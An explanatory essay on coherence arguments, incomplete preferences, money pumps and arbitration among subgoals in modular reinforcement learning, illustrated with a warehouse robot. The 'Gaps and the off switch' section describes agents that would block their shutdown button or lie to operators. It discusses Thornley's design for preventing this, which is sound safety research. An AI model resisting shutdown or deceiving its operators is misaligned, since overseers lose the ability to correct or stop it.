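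This last problem comes from assuming that more of each thing is better, regardless of when or where it arrives. If zone 1 supplies a hospital, an urgent parcel there may matter more than one in zone 2, and then the robot's earlier choices no longer look wasteful. Yudkowsky allows for this, since people can prefer some apples to others. But an observer who can divide the parcels into as many kinds as needed can explain away any waste.

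### Values at the end

The "toy coherence theorem" of AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell doesn't require trades or amounts. In their setup, a system moves through one state per time step. Its policy picks an action based on the current state and the time, and the action determines the next state. Only the final state has value. Wentworth and Lorell proved that some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value.

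Suppose a robot can move between any two of three parking bays at every step, and its policy is to stay where it is. If this policy is optimal, each bay must be at least as good as the other two, so all three must be equally good. But if the robot always leaves bay 3 for bay 1 and otherwise stays put, values of 1, 1 and 0 for bays 1, 2 and 3 fit its policy.

The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state s at time t is the highest value among the states that the system can reach in one step:

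V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), over every s′ within reach of s.

If an optimal policy sometimes moves to X when it could move to Y, and at the same time step sometimes does the reverse, then X and Y must have equal values, and so must the final states they lead to. If such equalities connect all the final states, they must all have the same value. Otherwise, Wentworth and Lorell sort the connected groups into an order that fits the rest of the policy, and use each group's place in the order as its value.

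In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth turns the equation into a check on systems that store estimates of value, as many learned selectors do. In his example, a player transforms a number between 0 and 99 each turn, and only the final number determines the score. From 23, the four permitted operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. The stored value of 23 on one turn should therefore equal the highest stored value among those four numbers on the next turn. An engineer can check this without knowing what any final number is worth. Wentworth concludes that a system whose values fail the check isn't maximising any utility over final numbers, although a small enough error might leave all its choices unchanged.

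The theorem depends on all the value coming at the end. If each step can carry its own reward, every policy is optimal for some choice of rewards, as in Shah's construction. Wentworth and Lorell accept this. They think consistency matters when a system acts now to influence something much later, and they don't claim that it restricts short-range goals.

That suits a robot's goal of having the parcels in the bay by closing time, but not its subgoal of keeping the battery above 20 per cent, which applies all day. A commenter on Wentworth's essay gave the human example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act with integrity along the way. Bob has goals, and knowing them would help us predict what he does, but he isn't simply maximising the value of a final state.

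What we count as part of the robot's state also matters. If the parked robot keeps a complete log of its movements and its state includes that log, two different pasts can never lead to the same state. The reversals then disappear, and staying put becomes an optimal policy for many sets of unequal values. Wentworth and Lorell also warn that the proof fails if the system is unsure which state it is in, as a robot usually is when it can't see around the next corner.

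### Ties and gaps

An agent's trade-offs can be consistent and still leave some outcomes unranked. Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference, indifference and a "preferential gap", which respond differently to a small improvement in one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. This distinction answers the argument that an agent's preferences must be complete because it has to choose something. On that argument, a robot that can either deliver parcels or clear the aisle prefers delivering if it always delivers, and is indifferent if it does each job on some days. But a robot that switches between the jobs may have a preferential gap instead.

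Engineers could test the robot by adding one percentage point of battery charge to the outcome in which it delivers the parcels. If the robot then delivers them every time, the two jobs were tied. If it still sometimes does one job and sometimes the other, its ranking probably has a gap.

Forcing people to choose can hide gaps in their rankings. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, without letting them report that they can't compare the two. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that someone who must choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the system, because she may choose at random and reverse her choice next time. This matters because, in their model, a system always defers to a fully rational overseer, but it stays under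 the supervision of one who makes mistakes only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants.

### What the theorems cover

Thornley rejects the first premise of the coherence argument. That premise needs a theorem proving that any agent that avoids waste can be represented as maximising expected utility, and none of the theorems people cite proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness and isn't about waste. Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences, isn't about waste either.

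Dutch book theorems are about sure losses that result from inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads and 70 cents for one worth a dollar on tails, and so spend $1.30 to get a dollar. This shows that something is wrong with their probabilities, but not that they must rank eggs against albums.

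The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to circumstances if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. The theorem is mathematically similar to the one about weights, with circumstances in place of subgoals and probabilities in place of weights. But it assumes that the agent already has complete and transitive preferences over the results.

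Shah thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd, because every theorem has assumptions and an English summary always leaves some out. He offered a small theorem of his own. If an agent has a price for moving between any two states, and nobody can profit by moving it through a series of states and back to the start, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, and Shah agreed that it assumed completeness, because it gave the agent a price for every move. They largely agreed on the mathematics, which leaves open whether gaps in an agent's preferences would make it worse off.

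### Two money pumps

In a money pump, an agent makes a series of trades that leaves it worse off than it could have been, even though it knew in advance which trades it would be offered. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, uses money pumps to defend each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions as a requirement of rationality. His arguments for the other conditions assume completeness, so they depend on whether a money pump can establish it.

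Let A be the outcome in which the robot delivers the parcels and has 20 per cent of its battery left, and let B be the outcome in which it clears the aisle. The robot prefers more charge to less, but its ranking has a gap between delivering the parcels and clearing the aisle. It prefers neither, and a few percentage points of charge don't change that.

The first pump uses a slightly worse version of A, called A−. The robot has set off with the parcels and will achieve A if it carries on, but it can turn round and head for the aisle instead. If it does, it can later turn back to the parcels, but the detour will leave it with only 15 per cent, which is outcome A−. The robot doesn't prefer A to B, so it may turn round. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may then turn back and end up with A− when it could have had A.

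The second pump adds A+, a slightly better version of A. The robot can take the parcels by the usual route and achieve A. Or it can drive to the aisle first, where it can either clear the pallet (B) or take a shortcut to the loading bay and finish with 25 per cent (A+). If it treats the drive as a swap of A for B, it may refuse because B is no better than A, and so lose the chance of A+.

The robot's preferences don't force it into either loss, whereas an agent with circular preferences prefers every trade that takes it round the loop. Thornley proposes a simple policy for avoiding the first pump, which is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, once the robot has given up A, it may clear the aisle but may not return for A−. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never ranked A− above B.

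Thornley proves that the policy never makes the robot take an option that it likes less than another available one, assuming that the robot knows what is coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy rules out an option because it is worse than A, and leaves only an option that is worse still. Then everything on offer at that point is worse than A, and a robot that looked ahead would have kept A.

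The policy depends only on what the agent has already turned down, so it doesn't settle the second pump, in which the robot takes A at the first step. There the robot has to compare whole plans. Driving to the aisle and then taking the shortcut leads to A+, while taking the usual route leads to A, so the robot should reject the usual route even though clearing the aisle is no better than A.

Gustafsson also needs the premise that if you prefer one thing to another, you would give up something, however small, to get it. Otherwise an agent could avoid every pump by never giving anything up. The premise is plausible for people but less obvious for machines. The language models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, for instance, wrote no better for the outcomes they ranked high.

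### A rule for agents with gaps

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), by Sami Petersen, turns this kind of planning into a general rule, building on the choice rule in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, an agent drops every option that is worse than another available option, and then any option that ties with one it has already dropped. Petersen applies the rule to plans. At each step, the agent finds the acceptable plans among those still open to it and picks one that wasn't worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier step.

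Petersen proved that an agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The agent's preferences needn't be complete or even transitive, as long as no loop of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. The result holds for agents that reconsider their plans at every step and for agents that reason backwards from the final choice. It also covers uncertain outcomes, but for agents that reconsider at every step, the proof then requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

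Uncertainty still makes it harder to say what an agent with gaps in its ranking should prefer. Let B+ be a slightly better version of B, and suppose the robot must choose between two plans whose results depend on a coin toss. The first plan gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails, and the second gives B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, the robot can't rank the two results. Yet the first plan gives an even chance of A+ or B+, which looks plainly better than the second plan's even chance of A or B. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that conflict in such cases. Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer the first plan, while Statewise Maximality permits it not to.

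An agent that avoids sure losses might behave as if it had no gaps in its ranking. In the first money pump, it will end up with A or B, never A−, so an observer could describe it as ranking A and B equally and both above A−. Thornley accepts this. But Petersen points out that the description fails when the options change. If the agent can choose from A+, A and B, it may take either A+ or B, which suggests that it ranks them equally. The observer would then expect it to pick B+ from A+, B and B+, but it may well pick A+.

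Options the agent didn't anticipate can close some of the gaps in its ranking, because an earlier choice may now rule something out. Petersen proved a limit on this. If the options fall into four classes, and the agent can compare options within a class but not between classes, it will remain free to choose among at least four options, however many unexpected ones it meets.

So an agent can have gaps in its ranking without wasting anything, but it needs memory and foresight. An agent with fixed weights needs neither. A robot that counts an urgent parcel as two ordinary ones keeps the six ordinary parcels in zone 1 and takes the three urgent ones in zone 2, and it can make each decision without knowing about the other. One forum commenter argued that any capable agent with gaps has an equally powerful counterpart with complete preferences, and that the counterpart will often be simpler. This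 seems to be the best reason to expect engineers or training to produce complete rankings. It is a reason of convenience, though, and a designer who wants gaps can choose to build in the memory and foresight they require.

### Committees and contracts

Gaps can arise when each of several parts of a system can block a change. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth imagines a two-member committee that changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever of the two pizzas it already has. Nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades, but no utility function over toppings represents its choices.

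Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many states. Each member has a utility function and vetoes any change that lowers it. The warehouse robot's three goals (a charged battery, delivered parcels and a clear aisle) give a committee with one member for each goal. Its members all accept a change exactly when the new outcome meets every goal that the old one did. The committee reproduces the 19 ranked pairs and the nine gaps that follow from the goals alone, which no committee of two could do.

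Markets are a larger example. A market's purchases depend on which traders hold the wealth, which depends on earlier trades, so two markets facing the same prices may respond differently to the same offer. A robot could work this way if its modules used a budget of credits to bid for control of the robot each hour. A delivery module that spent heavily in the morning would be outbid by the clearing module in the afternoon, even with parcels piling up. The credits are part of the robot's state, but someone who watches only the warehouse can't see them.

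Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees waste anything, after an argument with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with Lorell, explains why. In its example, John and David share a pizza and rate the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
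| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David get a few chances to swap their pizza for a random one, and either can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They would do better with a contract in which both give up these vetoes.

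A contract like this could leave David much worse off if there were many chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni and few to swap mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by removing each veto only with some probability, chosen so that anchovy turns up as often as before. Suppose that without a contract the pair have mushroom on 40 per cent of nights, anchovy on 40 and pepperoni on 20. The contract moves 10 per cent of nights from mushroom to anchovy and 10 per cent from anchovy to pepperoni, so the figures become 30, 40 and 30. David's average rating rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 1.8 to 1.9.

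The same trick works whenever the system prefers one option to another and ranks a third against neither. If there is no such trio, a utility function already fits the preferences, with unranked options treated as ties. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps in its ranking has an incentive to fill them. They similarly challenge economists who deny that a market behaves like a single agent, arguing that if traders are leaving gains unclaimed, somebody could earn a fee by arranging the contracts.

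Thornley replies that the veto rule causes the loss, not the gaps. John and David reject every swap that isn't an immediate improvement for both, without considering what it might lead to. A single agent with the same gaps could plan ahead and accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni, as the robot accepts the drive to the aisle on the way to A+. Petersen makes the same criticism, and the proof that such an agent never misses a sure gain supports it. Wentworth and Lorell had already listed this short-sightedness as a weakness, since their members ignore the future when they trade but think about it when they sign contracts. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the members agree about which offers are likely to come up.

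The contract argument is stronger against a real committee, whose members are separate and can't see the whole plan. But it then requires that the members be able to make a deal. In his debate with Soares, Wentworth said that nobody will persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy on better terms. Soares answered that this is why artificial intelligence, unlike a pancreas, is a danger to humanity.

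### Gaps and the off switch

Thornley is interested in gaps because they might make a capable agent indifferent to being switched off. The idea is to train an agent that has a preference between two futures only if it runs for the same length of time in both. Suppose the agent can either leave its shutdown button alone or spend the first hour blocking it. If it leaves the button alone, it earns 1 point in that hour and then has a 90 per cent chance of being shut down. Blocking the button earns nothing but reduces the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent. Either way, the agent earns 2 more points if it is still running in the second hour.

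An agent that maximises its expected total blocks the button, because blocking it earns an expected 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points and leaving it alone earns 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each time of shutdown. If shutdown comes after one hour, leaving the button alone earns 1 point and blocking it earns 0. If shutdown comes after two hours, leaving it alone earns 3 and blocking it earns 2. Leaving the button alone is better in both cases, so the agent does that.

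This assumes that the agent has to give something up in order to block. A commenter objected that an agent might have spare moments when it could disable the button without giving anything up, or might need fewer resources to lie to its operators than to collect accurate data. Then leaving the button alone would no longer be better in every case, and the rule wouldn't forbid interference.

Wentworth's more basic worry about Petersen's rule was that an agent free to choose between a plan in which someone presses the button and a plan in which nobody does will still pick one at the start and carry it out. If it picked the second, it might defend the button against its operators, even though it had no preference between the plans beforehand. Petersen replied that a gap means the agent has no reason to shift the odds towards either result, and that other parts of Thornley's design have to ensure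 that it doesn't do so anyway. Wentworth has since said that he is reasonably optimistic about solving the problem, but that the gap must show in what the agent does and not just in the preferences its designers gave it.

### Which mechanisms the arguments reach

The argument from waste applies most directly to mechanisms that add up scores. If a robot scores urgent parcels on one scale in zone 1 and another in zone 2, it could deliver more of everything if its engineers used a single scale. The argument also applies to learned selectors whose training rewards the total delivered, but only for the trade-offs that come up in training. A selector trained in one building may behave as if an urgent parcel were worth three ordinary ones, but we can't assume it will keep to that rate in a building with a different layout.

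Money pumps affect systems that rank some outcomes and will give something up to move between them. The risk of these losses gives such a system a reason to avoid cycles, and to plan ahead if its ranking has gaps. Modules with vetoes can suffer the losses in the pizza example, but a charging circuit that can block the wheels cannot make a contract to avoid them. An engineer or a training process has to fill the gap, and the resulting trade-off reflects what that engineer or process rewarded.

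A fixed order of priority over outcomes has no gaps to fill. Rotas, coin tosses and earliest-deadline-first scheduling don't rank outcomes, so these arguments, like Grace's, don't apply to them. A rota may still happen to divide the day efficiently, in which case weights will fit it as they fit any other efficient schedule. Those weights may change if someone moves the charger.

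## Voting and adding up scores among subgoals

When subgoals vote on actions or add up scores for them, each subgoal's module can have an orderly ranking of the actions even if the combination does not.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose the warehouse robot's three modules rank its three jobs like this:

| Module | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Charge | Clear | Deliver |
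| Delivery | Deliver | Charge | Clear |
| Aisle | Clear | Deliver | Charge |

The battery module ranks the jobs by how much charge each leaves. The delivery module ranks charging second because a full battery will allow more deliveries later, and the aisle module ranks delivering second because some of the parcels are stacked against the fallen pallet. If the modules vote on two jobs at a time, charging beats clearing, clearing beats delivering, and delivering beats charging, each by two votes to one.

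The robot still has to pick a job. If the arbiter drops the loser of each vote, the winner is always the job left out of the first vote. For example, if the first vote is between charging and clearing, the robot ends up delivering. If the arbiter takes the jobs in the order a programmer listed them, the programmer has decided what the robot does, probably without meaning to.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't remove the problem. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel and the philosopher Avishai Margalit consider a rule that picks one option over another if it is better on at least eleven of twelve criteria. They show that even this rule can go in a circle once there are twelve options. Suppose the first of twelve modules ranks twelve jobs from 1 to 12, and each later module moves the previous module's top job to the bottom. Job 1 then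 beats job 2 by eleven votes to one, job 2 beats job 3 by the same margin, and so on to job 12, which beats job 1. Requiring unanimity prevents circles, but it turns the modules into a committee with vetoes, which leaves some pairs of options unranked.

Majority voting can produce any pattern of results between pairs, as McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*. We can make job A beat job B without affecting any other pair by adding two modules that both rank A just above B. One module ranks all the other jobs below A and B, and the other ranks them above A and B in reverse order. Their votes cancel on every other pair. So if we know that a robot's modules vote by majority, but not how many modules there are, we can't rule out any pattern of choices between pairs of jobs.

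### One person, three criteria

The mathematician Kenneth May thought that one person's preferences could form the same kind of circle when that person judges by several criteria. May (1954), *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reports an experiment in which 62 college students chose between three imaginary marriage partners. Candidate A was very intelligent, plain and well off, B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. A is better than B on intelligence and wealth, B is better than C on intelligence and looks, and C is better than A on looks and wealth.

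Seventeen of the 62 students chose in a circle, about as many as the 15 or 16 expected if all 62 had tossed coins. But all seventeen chose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is the circle produced by picking whichever option is better on most of the criteria. If their circles had come from coin tosses, the chance of all seventeen going in that direction would have been one in 131,072. May seems to be right that these students were counting criteria, or doing something close to it.

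May concluded that utility theory can't even approximate people's preferences in many economic situations. The experiment only weakly supports such a broad claim. The choices were hypothetical, and the candidates were unusually well suited to eliciting inconsistent choices. Even so, 45 of the students ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

Whether a circle is a mistake depends on what the criteria are for. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare a panel of doctors choosing a treatment with a public choosing a social programme. The doctors are all trying to help one patient, so their choices should perhaps be as consistent as one person's. Members of the public have their own interests, so even a fair procedure may produce a circle. A robot's modules could resemble either group. If the engineers care only about goods moved, the battery module is like a doctor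 advising on how to move them, and a circle means the vote has combined the advice badly. If they also care about a clear aisle for its own sake, there may be no best job.

### Adding up learned scores

Adding up scores can't produce a circle on a single occasion, because each action gets one total and the totals are numbers. In modular reinforcement learning, each module learns its scores from its own reward. Its score for an action, usually written Qᵢ(s, a), is the total future reward that module i expects if the system takes action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The system takes the action with the highest sum

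Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a).

Russell and Zimdars (2003) called this method Q-decomposition in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and Nathan Sprague and Dana Ballard published an equivalent method the same year. One attraction is that each module can ignore most of the world. Sprague and Ballard's test world, which later researchers adapted, has a rabbit that must find food and avoid a wolf. On a grid of 25 squares, the rabbit, food and wolf can be arranged in 25³ = 15,625 ways, but a module that ignores either the wolf or the food has to learn about only 25² = 625 arrangements.

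Adding up scores works only if each module's scores reflect what the whole system will do. In Q-learning, a common method, each module scores an action as if that module would choose every later action. Suppose a robot can do only one more job, charging or delivering. Each job gives a reward of 10 to its own module and nothing to the other, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. Either job gets a total of 10. But each module scores waiting at 9, as if the robot will do that module's job next, so waiting gets a total of 18 and the robot waits forever.

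A method called Sarsa avoids this by learning from the action the system actually takes next. If the robot will charge after waiting, the battery module scores waiting at 9 and the delivery module scores it at 0. Russell and Zimdars showed that the combined policy is then the best one for the whole system. However, the modules' rewards have to add up to what the designer cares about, so their units matter.

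In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, Simpkins (2017) describes a rabbit with a wolf to its right and food just beyond the wolf. The food module scores moving right at 0.8 and left at 0.62, while the wolf module scores right at −0.4 and left at 0.95. The scores add up to 0.4 for right and 1.57 for left, so the rabbit moves left and gets away from the wolf.

If a programmer multiplies the food module's rewards by 10, its scores become 8 and 6.2. The totals are now 7.6 for moving right and 7.15 for moving left, so the rabbit walks into the wolf. By itself, the food module would still lead to the same choices as before, because all its scores have grown by the same factor. The rabbit's choice flips once the multiplier exceeds 7.5, because 7.5 times the food module's original margin for moving right (0.18) equals the wolf module's margin for moving left (1.35).

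The units therefore determine how much food counts relative to safety, even if the programmers picked them for convenience. The rabbit has a single ranking of its moves under either set of units. But a trade-off that depends on whether a programmer wrote 1 or 10 in a file is poor evidence that either the programmers or the rabbit weighed food against safety.

### Five conditions and Arrow's theorem

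Teams that write all their modules together can agree on units. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) were interested in a harder case in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, where a programmer writes part of a system, leaves the rest to learning, and may combine modules whose goals conflict. They looked for an arbitrator that would meet five conditions:

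- **Universality:** it can handle any set of modules.
- **Unanimity:** if every module ranks one action above another, so does the arbitrator.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** its ranking of two actions depends only on the modules' ratings of those two.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the scale of a module's scores doesn't change the result.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single module always gets its way.

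No arbitrator that ranks three or more actions can meet all five conditions. This follows from a theorem about combining citizens' rankings into one, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published around 1950. Modules have scores as well as rankings, but the theorem still applies because the conditions let the arbitrator use only the order of each module's scores. Under independence, the arbitrator must rank charging against delivering using only each module's scores for those two jobs. If changing a module's zero point and units must not affect the result, scores of 9 and 8 must have the same effect as scores of 900 and 2.

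The robot's circular vote shows how one module can end up overruling the other two. Suppose the arbitrator follows the battery and delivery modules whenever they agree. Both rank charging above clearing, so the arbitrator does too. If it also ranks delivering above clearing, it sides with the delivery module against the other two. If it doesn't, it must rank charging above delivering, which sides with the battery module against the other two.

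A module that can overrule the others on one pair can do so on every pair. Suppose the battery module can put charging above delivering against the votes of the other two. If it ranks charging first, delivering second and clearing third, while both other modules rank delivering first, the arbitrator must rank charging above delivering and, by unanimity, delivering above clearing. It therefore ranks charging above clearing, however the other modules rank that pair. Repeating this step for other pairs makes the battery module a dictator. The general proof starts with all the modules, which can together decide every pair because of unanimity, and shrinks the group in the same way until one module is left.

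This argument depends on the zero point of each module's scores being arbitrary, as well as the units. If every score is positive and only the units can change, an arbitrator can multiply the modules' scores together and meet the other four conditions. Suppose two modules score one job at 4 and 2 and another at 1 and 6. The products are 8 and 6, so the first job ranks higher. Multiplying the first module's scores by ten gives 80 and 60, which keeps the same order, but adding ten to them instead gives 28 and 66, which puts the second job ahead. In a task that never ends, giving a module the same bonus at every step raises all its scores equally and doesn't change what it recommends, so its zero point is usually as arbitrary as its units.

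Arrow's theorem also requires the arbitrator to produce a consistent ranking, which isn't on the list. Majority voting among three modules without ties meets all five listed conditions and fails only this requirement. This matters for the ranking reading of the claim that arbitration gives a system preferences, because a mechanism for combining subgoals doesn't automatically produce a consistent ranking. When there are three or more actions, a designer has to give up one of the five reasonable properties to get one.

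Bhat and colleagues proposed treating arbitration as scheduling instead. The arbitrator decides which module acts next without comparing how strongly the modules' scores favour their choices, and the programmer states the trade-offs between subgoals explicitly. Scheduling avoids the theorem because the choice can depend on things other than the modules' ratings, such as the time or the distance to the wolf. One module dictates the action at any moment, but a different one can do so later. A rota of modules, which compares no scores, meets all five conditions in this loose sense.

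### An arbitrator with its own reward

Bhat and colleagues called their arbitrator a "benevolent dictator" but didn't specify how it should choose. Simpkins and Isbell (2019) proposed a way in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, with a program called Arbi-Q. Its arbitrator is a reinforcement learner whose only actions are to hand control to one module or another. It doesn't use the modules' scores, and learns instead from a separate reward that represents the purpose of the whole system.

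In the rabbit world, the food module receives a reward of 1 for a meal and −0.1 for every other step. The wolf module receives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. The arbitrator receives 1 for a meal, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for a step with neither. Simpkins calculates that when the wolf stands between the rabbit and the food, handing control to the food module is worth 0.5 to the arbitrator and handing it to the wolf module is worth 0.95, so the rabbit runs.

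To imitate a module written by someone else, Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10. The system that adds up scores then settled at a lower level of performance than before, while Arbi-Q did as well as it had with matching units. They measured performance by the arbitrator's reward, which gives Arbi-Q some advantage because it trained on that reward. The test is still fair evidence that changing a module's units doesn't harm Arbi-Q.

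But Arbi-Q can only take an action that some module ranks first, so it misses compromises. If the two modules score running to the food 10 and 0, running away 0 and 10, and moving sideways 8 and 8, adding up the scores picks the sideways move and Arbi-Q never does. In *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) tested Arbi-Q on the rabbit world, a racetrack and the video game Qbert. It was unaffected by units, as expected, but it learned slowly and settled on worse policies than their own method. In their version of the rabbit world, the predator follows the rabbit nearly all the time, so giving the food module full control can be fatal, and never doing so leaves the food uneaten.

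Their own arbitrator gives each module a weight between 0 and 1 in each state and adds up the weighted scores. It learns the weights from a reward for the whole system, so it can give a low weight to a module whose scores are on too large a scale. It did well on all three tasks. Because the weights depend on the state, the trade-off between food and safety can differ from square to square, and only the overall reward connects these trade-offs.

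The arbitrator's reward has most of the features of a preference of the whole system, more than most of the systems described so far. It ranks outcomes for the rabbit rather than for a module, and changing any module's units does not change the ranking. The arbitrator also responds to new information while it is learning. If the wolf became slower, the arbitrator could learn to give control to the food module more often.

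However, a programmer chose the numbers, and they oddly make a quiet step worth the same as an even chance of a meal or of being eaten, since 0.5 is halfway between 0 and 1. Simpkins and Isbell call the overall goal "LiveLongProsper", but being eaten scores only half a point less than a quiet step, and the rabbit then reappears elsewhere. A preference can still guide a system when it comes from outside, just as people's taste for sugar guides them even though they didn't choose it.

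The stronger objection is that Simpkins and Isbell also allow a programmer to write the arbitrator by hand. One line of code could give control to the wolf module whenever the wolf is within two squares, and to the food module otherwise. The modules and the division of labour would be the same, but the arbitrator would contain no ranking of outcomes. A learned arbitrator might end up with the same rule. If engineers then stopped its training and kept only a table of which module to use in each state, neither arbitrator could adjust to a slower wolf.

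### What each condition costs

Developers of language models also combine ratings, usually from people. They fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to comparisons made by many annotators. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that Arrow's theorem applies here, so every such method gives up one of the classical conditions, and that designers usually don't say which one. The consequences vary considerably with the condition given up.

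Giving up universality means accepting only some combinations of modules. For example, if three modules are choosing between slow, medium and fast driving and none of them ranks medium last, majority voting can't go in a circle. When their favourite speeds are ordered from slowest to fastest, the middle one wins. This restriction gives up little when subgoals disagree about the amount of one thing. It doesn't help with choosing between charging, delivering and clearing, and adding a module that prefers both extremes to the middle could make the voting circular again. Reward model training commonly restricts everyone's ratings to weighted sums of the same features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) compares this to the restricted rankings studied in social choice theory, and notes that desirable conditions can still fail under it.

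One of these conditions is unanimity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains a theorem by Ge and colleagues about the standard way of fitting reward models. They construct two nearly identical candidates, one of which everybody prefers, and prove that the fitted model can rank the other higher. This can happen because the fit minimises total error over all the comparisons, and misranking two nearly identical candidates adds very little error. When a robot's choice among subgoals violates unanimity, another action would have served every subgoal better. A typed list that puts charging first regardless of the modules' ratings violates unanimity, although it meets the other conditions and gives a consistent ranking.

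When engineers try to put the modules' scores on a common scale, the condition they are most likely to break is independence. They can rescale each module's scores so that its best available action gets 1 and its worst gets 0, then add them up. Suppose two modules score charging at 10 and delivering at 9, and a third scores charging at 0 and delivering at 10. After rescaling, charging wins by 2 to 1. Now suppose the robot can also sweep, which the first two modules score at 0 and the third at 5. Charging still gets 2 and sweeping gets only 0.5, but delivering now gets 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8, so adding sweeping switches the robot's choice from charging to delivering.

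The new result may well be the better one, although the change looks like a fault. The low scores for sweeping show that the first two modules have only a slight preference for charging over delivering, which nobody could tell from the first pair alone. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls Arrow's independence condition an unfortunate idea, and blames it on a philosophy that discouraged economists from using any information about utility beyond what choices reveal. That criticism is persuasive for robots, because engineers can read the modules' scores directly. They can also restore a stable ranking by rescaling the scores against a fixed best and worst case, such as a full battery and a stranding, instead of the best and worst options on the list. But the choice of those cases determines how much each module's scores count relative to the others'.

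Allowing a dictator is simple and gives a consistent ranking. One module determines the choice, and the others only break its ties. If the battery module is the dictator, the robot will give up any number of parcels for one more percentage point of charge.

### Comparable scores and Harsanyi's theorem

Giving up scale invariance means treating the modules' scores as amounts of the same thing. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 seems to favour this approach. Suppose the system and each of its modules rank gambles by expected utility, and the system ranks two gambles as equal whenever every module does. Then the system's utility function is a weighted sum of the modules' utility functions, plus a constant.

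A coin toss shows why only weighted sums fit. Suppose outcome X scores 1 with the delivery module and 0 with the aisle module, Y scores 0 and 1, and Z scores ½ with both. An even gamble between X and Y has an expected score of ½ for each module. Both modules therefore rate the gamble equal to Z, so the system must too, which puts the utility of Z halfway between the utilities of X and Y. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture.

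But the theorem assumes that the system already has a single ranking, and only describes its form. It also doesn't supply the weights. If a programmer multiplies one module's scores by 10 and divides its weight by 10, the ranking stays the same, so the theorem doesn't determine how much food should make the rabbit accept a given risk of being eaten. Someone has to set that tradeoff, or it has to come from a common source of reward. *Decentralized reinforcement learning* (Chang and Kaushik, 2020) describes one such source, a market where modules trade with one another for the right to act. Payments in one currency make the modules' ratings comparable, and under suitable auction rules the whole society of modules can act like a single agent.

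Even when scores are in the same units, the ranking they give may change over time. Suppose the battery module gives charging 3 points and halves that for each hour of delay, while the delivery module gives delivering 2 points and multiplies that by 0.9 for each hour. At nine o'clock, charging at noon scores 3 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.4 and delivering at noon scores 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.5, so the robot plans to deliver. At noon, charging scores 3 and delivering scores 2, so the robot charges instead, even though it has learned nothing new. Adding up scores reliably gives a stable ranking only if the modules discount the future at the same rate.

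Harsanyi's theorem also requires the modules to assign the same probabilities. Suppose the delivery module's map shows the north door open and the aisle module's map shows it shut. Both modules would give a high score to a plan that puts parcels first if the door is open and the aisle first if it is shut, because each module's own job comes first according to its map. The importance of parcels relative to the aisle then depends on which map is right, so a fixed set of weights can't describe the plan.

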